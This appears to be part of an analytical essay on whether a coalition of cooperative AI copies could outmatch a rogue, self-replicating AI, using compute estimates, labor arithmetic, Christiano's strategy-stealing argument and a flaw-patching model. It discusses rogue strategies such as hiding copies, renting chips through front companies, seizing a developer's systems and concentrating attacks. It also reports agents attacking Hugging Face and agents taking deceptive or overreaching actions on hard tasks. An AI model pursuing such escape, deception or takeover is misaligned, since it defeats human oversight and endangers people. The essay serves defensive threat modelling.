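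If governments agreed to slow down AI development because it had become too dangerous, a rogue AI that had only managed to survive wouldn't slow down with them, and its disadvantage would shrink. But a visible rogue might unite its opponents. In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, constant crises caused by rogue AIs push the major powers to cooperate.

Nobody has measured whether cooperative or uncooperative AI would spread faster. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* treats cooperative and uncooperative AI work as two pools that compete to build future AI. Its central estimate gives neither pool an advantage, but the ranges are wide in both directions, so the result depends largely on the reader's assumptions.

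### How much computing power a rogue could get

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were probably running, if chips take three months to install. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter and Chinese companies just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

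The companies that build the most advanced models use less than half of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are quite uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

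Concentrated ownership of computing hardware should help the coalition, because five companies could search most of the world's large data centers for a rogue AI. But they rent much of their hardware to other companies, and a rogue AI that pays its bills through a front company may look like any other customer.

In one rough estimate from the self-copying debate, a very large model running on 160 H100s produces 15,000 tokens a second. If each copy needs 50 tokens a second, those chips can serve 300 copies, and a rogue with 10,000 copies would need about 5,300 chips. At $1 per chip per hour, they would cost about $47 million a year. These figures don't show how much computing power a rogue could obtain.

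| Computing power the rogue controls | H100 equivalents | Share of the 16 million running | Everyone else's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough rented chips for 10,000 copies | 5,300 | 0.03% | 3,000 to 1 |
| As much as smugglers took into China through 2025 | 660,000 | 4% | 23 to 1 |
| Everything OpenAI used in December 2025 | 1.7 million | 11% | 8 to 1 |

The smuggling figure is the median of an estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* that ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling is only an analogy here, since people did it and no single AI controls the chips, but it shows that large amounts of hardware can change hands against a government's wishes.

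In the last case, a rogue takes over a developer's own systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to rent or steal thousands of chips, because OpenAI was already running the agents for its tests. A rogue inside a developer could start with far more copies than one that has to rent its hardware, but the developer can turn the chips off once it notices the rogue.

AIs have shown little sign so far of trying to build up power in this way. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face attack came a month later, but most of the agents involved seem to have been trying to find out how a test scored their work.

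### From computing power to usable labor

A coalition can't put all its copies to work against a rogue. Most of them serve customers, write software or do research. Those assigned to defense often repeat one another's work, as when several groups report the same flaw to the same maintainer. The labor that counts is therefore

copies × share assigned to the task × share of the work that isn't duplicated

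Suppose, for illustration, that a coalition has 1,000,000 copies of an AI and a rogue has 10,000 equally capable copies. If the coalition assigns 5% of its copies to defense and half of their work is duplicated, it has the equivalent of 25,000 useful copies on defense. If the rogue uses all of its copies well, the coalition's advantage falls from 100:1 to 2.5:1.

The coalition could double its useful labor by adding another million copies and assigning them in the same proportions as the existing ones. It could also move 50,000 existing copies from other work to defense, or eliminate the duplicated work. In an emergency, reassigning copies would be much quicker than building data centers for new ones. The coalition's total computing power therefore matters less at first than whether companies will interrupt profitable work to help defend systems they don't own.

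The law also limits what the coalition's copies may do. Barten and Martin (2025) point out in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that a security company may have few legal options outside its clients' servers, and that police can usually act only on their own territory and only after someone breaks a law. A rogue can spread to any machine it manages to enter. But Barten and Martin note that defenders may have advantages a rogue lacks, such as legal access to money and staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities.

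The rogue loses labor too:

- It has to hide. Some copies must cover their tracks, move to new machines and work slowly enough to avoid attention.
- It has to keep its hardware. Cloud companies close suspicious accounts and owners repair infected machines, so some copies must keep earning money or breaking into replacements. Human criminals want the same stolen machines, and many of those machines are too small to run the best models.
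- It can't coordinate openly. Messages between cells help investigators connect them, but cells that never communicate will repeat one another's work.

Suppose hiding takes 30% of the rogue's labor, hardware takes another 20%, and half of the remaining work is duplicated. The rogue then has the equivalent of 2,500 useful copies, and the coalition's advantage rises to 10 to 1. Depending on which reasonable-sounding guesses we use, the same 100-to-1 advantage in copies can become an effective advantage of anywhere from 2.5 to 1 to 10 to 1, or well outside that range.

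The result changes much more if the rogue controls a developer's chips. If it had OpenAI's computing power from December 2025, the coalition would have eight times as much hardware. If the coalition still used only 5% of its capacity for defense and duplicated half the work, a rogue that wasted nothing would have about five times as much useful labor as the coalition.

The rogue can also choose where to concentrate its copies. If the coalition divides its 25,000 useful copies evenly among 5,000 organizations, each gets five. A rogue that sends 2,500 copies against one of them outnumbers its defenders by 500 to 1. Work on shared software reduces this problem, because a fix for a web server can protect every organization that uses it. But each organization still has its own passwords, settings and staff to protect, and copies elsewhere can't help with those unless the organization gives them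 access.

### Copying the rogue's best strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a more general reason to expect the larger side to do well. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with other goals controls 1%. If people divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, each group can follow the same kind of plan as the AI. By symmetry, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people should keep about 99% of the total. The argument depends on the assumption named in the title, which is that for any strategy the AI could use to gain long-term influence, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable one. For example, if the AI makes money by trading, a group of people can use its own AI to trade in the same way and keep the profit.

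Christiano thinks the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to be a useful starting point, and he lists eleven ways it can fail. He thinks the most important is that people may not know how to build capable AIs that share their goals. If every capable AI pursued its own goals, building one would be a good strategy for the AI but a bad one for people.

Several of the other failures involve destruction. People need food, clean air and a working society, so an AI that needs none of these could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people would have no equivalent threat. A minority could also threaten to destroy the world unless the majority gave it half of everything, a strategy the majority can't copy because it has more to lose.

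Other failures come from how each side uses its resources. If the AI devotes all its resources to long-term influence and people devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI could end up with around 10% of the influence instead of 1%. The same effect weakens a coalition that uses only 5% of its copies for defense. AIs with goals that are easy to state might also coordinate more easily than 99 groups of people would.

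Christiano claims only that the majority has an equally good strategy available, not that it should wait to see what the minority does. Critics who object that copying is useless against an opponent that strikes first and leaves no one to copy it misread this a little, since the majority could strike first as well. But to do that, it has to know that the rogue exists and where its copies are, while the rogue can easily find hospitals and power stations. Christiano also points out that a large majority can simply stop the minority instead of copying it, but this too requires finding the rogue in time.

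In computer security, the coalition can easily copy the rogue's search for flaws. But each flaw found gives the rogue a possible way into other people's machines, while the coalition is no safer until it fixes the flaw or blocks the attack in some other way.

### When the coalition finds more than it can fix

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as safe as soon as defenders find it. Adding a limit on fixing shows when a coalition's larger numbers stop helping. As before, a program has N flaws, the rogue spends effort A on searching and the coalition spends effort D. Let F be the most flaws the coalition can fix before the rogue attacks. The number of flaws the rogue can expect to find and use is

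min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D, F))/N

The coalition can fix at most F flaws, and no more than it finds. The result includes flaws that defenders know about but haven't fixed, so it is broader than a count of zero-days.

Suppose the program has 100 flaws and the rogue's effort is 10. The table shows how many flaws it can use.

| Coalition's search effort | 6 flaws can be fixed | 60 can be fixed | All 100 can be fixed |
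|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 9.4 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 9.4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 4 | 0 |

If the coalition can fix only six flaws, the rogue can use 9.4 of the ten it finds, whether the coalition outnumbers it 10 to 1 or 100 to 1. If the coalition can fix 60, the rogue can use four. Adding searchers helps the coalition only until it finds as many flaws as it can fix, and after that only faster fixing helps. By May 2026, only about 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported had known patches, so a limit of six is less extreme than it looks.

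The limit on fixes doesn't restrict the rogue in the same way. When the coalition can fix only six of the 100 flaws, a rogue that doubles its effort from 10 to 20 goes from an average of 9.4 usable flaws to 18.8, and the coalition can't offset that by searching more. The coalition has to fix more than 90 flaws before a rogue with an effort of 10 averages fewer than one usable flaw.

Extra copies could still help if they raise the limit, for example by running tests that are holding up fixes, but they won't raise it while every fix needs the same maintainer's approval.

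Copies can also help the coalition choose which flaws to fix. The formula assumes the six fixes fall at random among the 100 flaws, so on average they remove only 0.6 of the rogue's ten. If the coalition knew which ten flaws the rogue would find and fixed six of those, the rogue would be left with four, the same as the average result of fixing 60 at random. The coalition can't know this exactly, but if it has the rogue's model, it can run many searches with it and fix the flaws that turn up most often. This would work less well if the rogue switched to a different model.

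The time before an attack matters too. A coalition that can fix six flaws a month can fix 60 in ten months, if programmers don't add new ones. A rogue that strikes in the first month can still use 9.4 flaws, but one that needs ten months to gather hardware can use only four. So when investigators close the rogue's accounts and find its cells, they also give maintainers more time to fix flaws, even if they never eliminate the rogue.

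When the coalition can't fix a flaw in time, it can disconnect the vulnerable machine, turn off the affected feature or watch more closely for intruders. Copies can do much of this work on different machines at the same time if the owners allow it, so a large coalition may be able to protect its most important systems well before it can repair them all. However, a hospital or power grid can't stay disconnected for long. The model leaves out these protective measures and so makes extra copies look less useful than they are.

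### Beyond software

A rogue might attack through biology, physical infrastructure or persuasion instead. Barten and Martin argue that defense has to hold in every domain where a victory would be enough for an AI to take over, which they call the "single domain theorem". This is true by definition, so the dispute is over which domains qualify. A worldwide cyberattack, for example, might cause enormous damage without giving an AI lasting control. Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favoring attack and computer security as moderately favoring it, and they are unsure about persuasion, but they call all these ratings speculative. Extra AI copies may help defenders less in biology than in software, because a coalition that designs a vaccine in a day still has to test, manufacture and distribute it. In a reply, Seth Herd argues that the proposed defenses could provide months or years of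 extra safety against AIs of roughly human ability but wouldn't hold against one that could invent and plan at a far higher level. Barten answers that there is no consensus on whether attack or defense would win and that people should prepare for both. When another commenter, Ben Pace, objected that much of the article seemed to be written by AI, Barten confirmed that he and Martin had used AI but said that about half of the text was written without it and that they stood by all of it.
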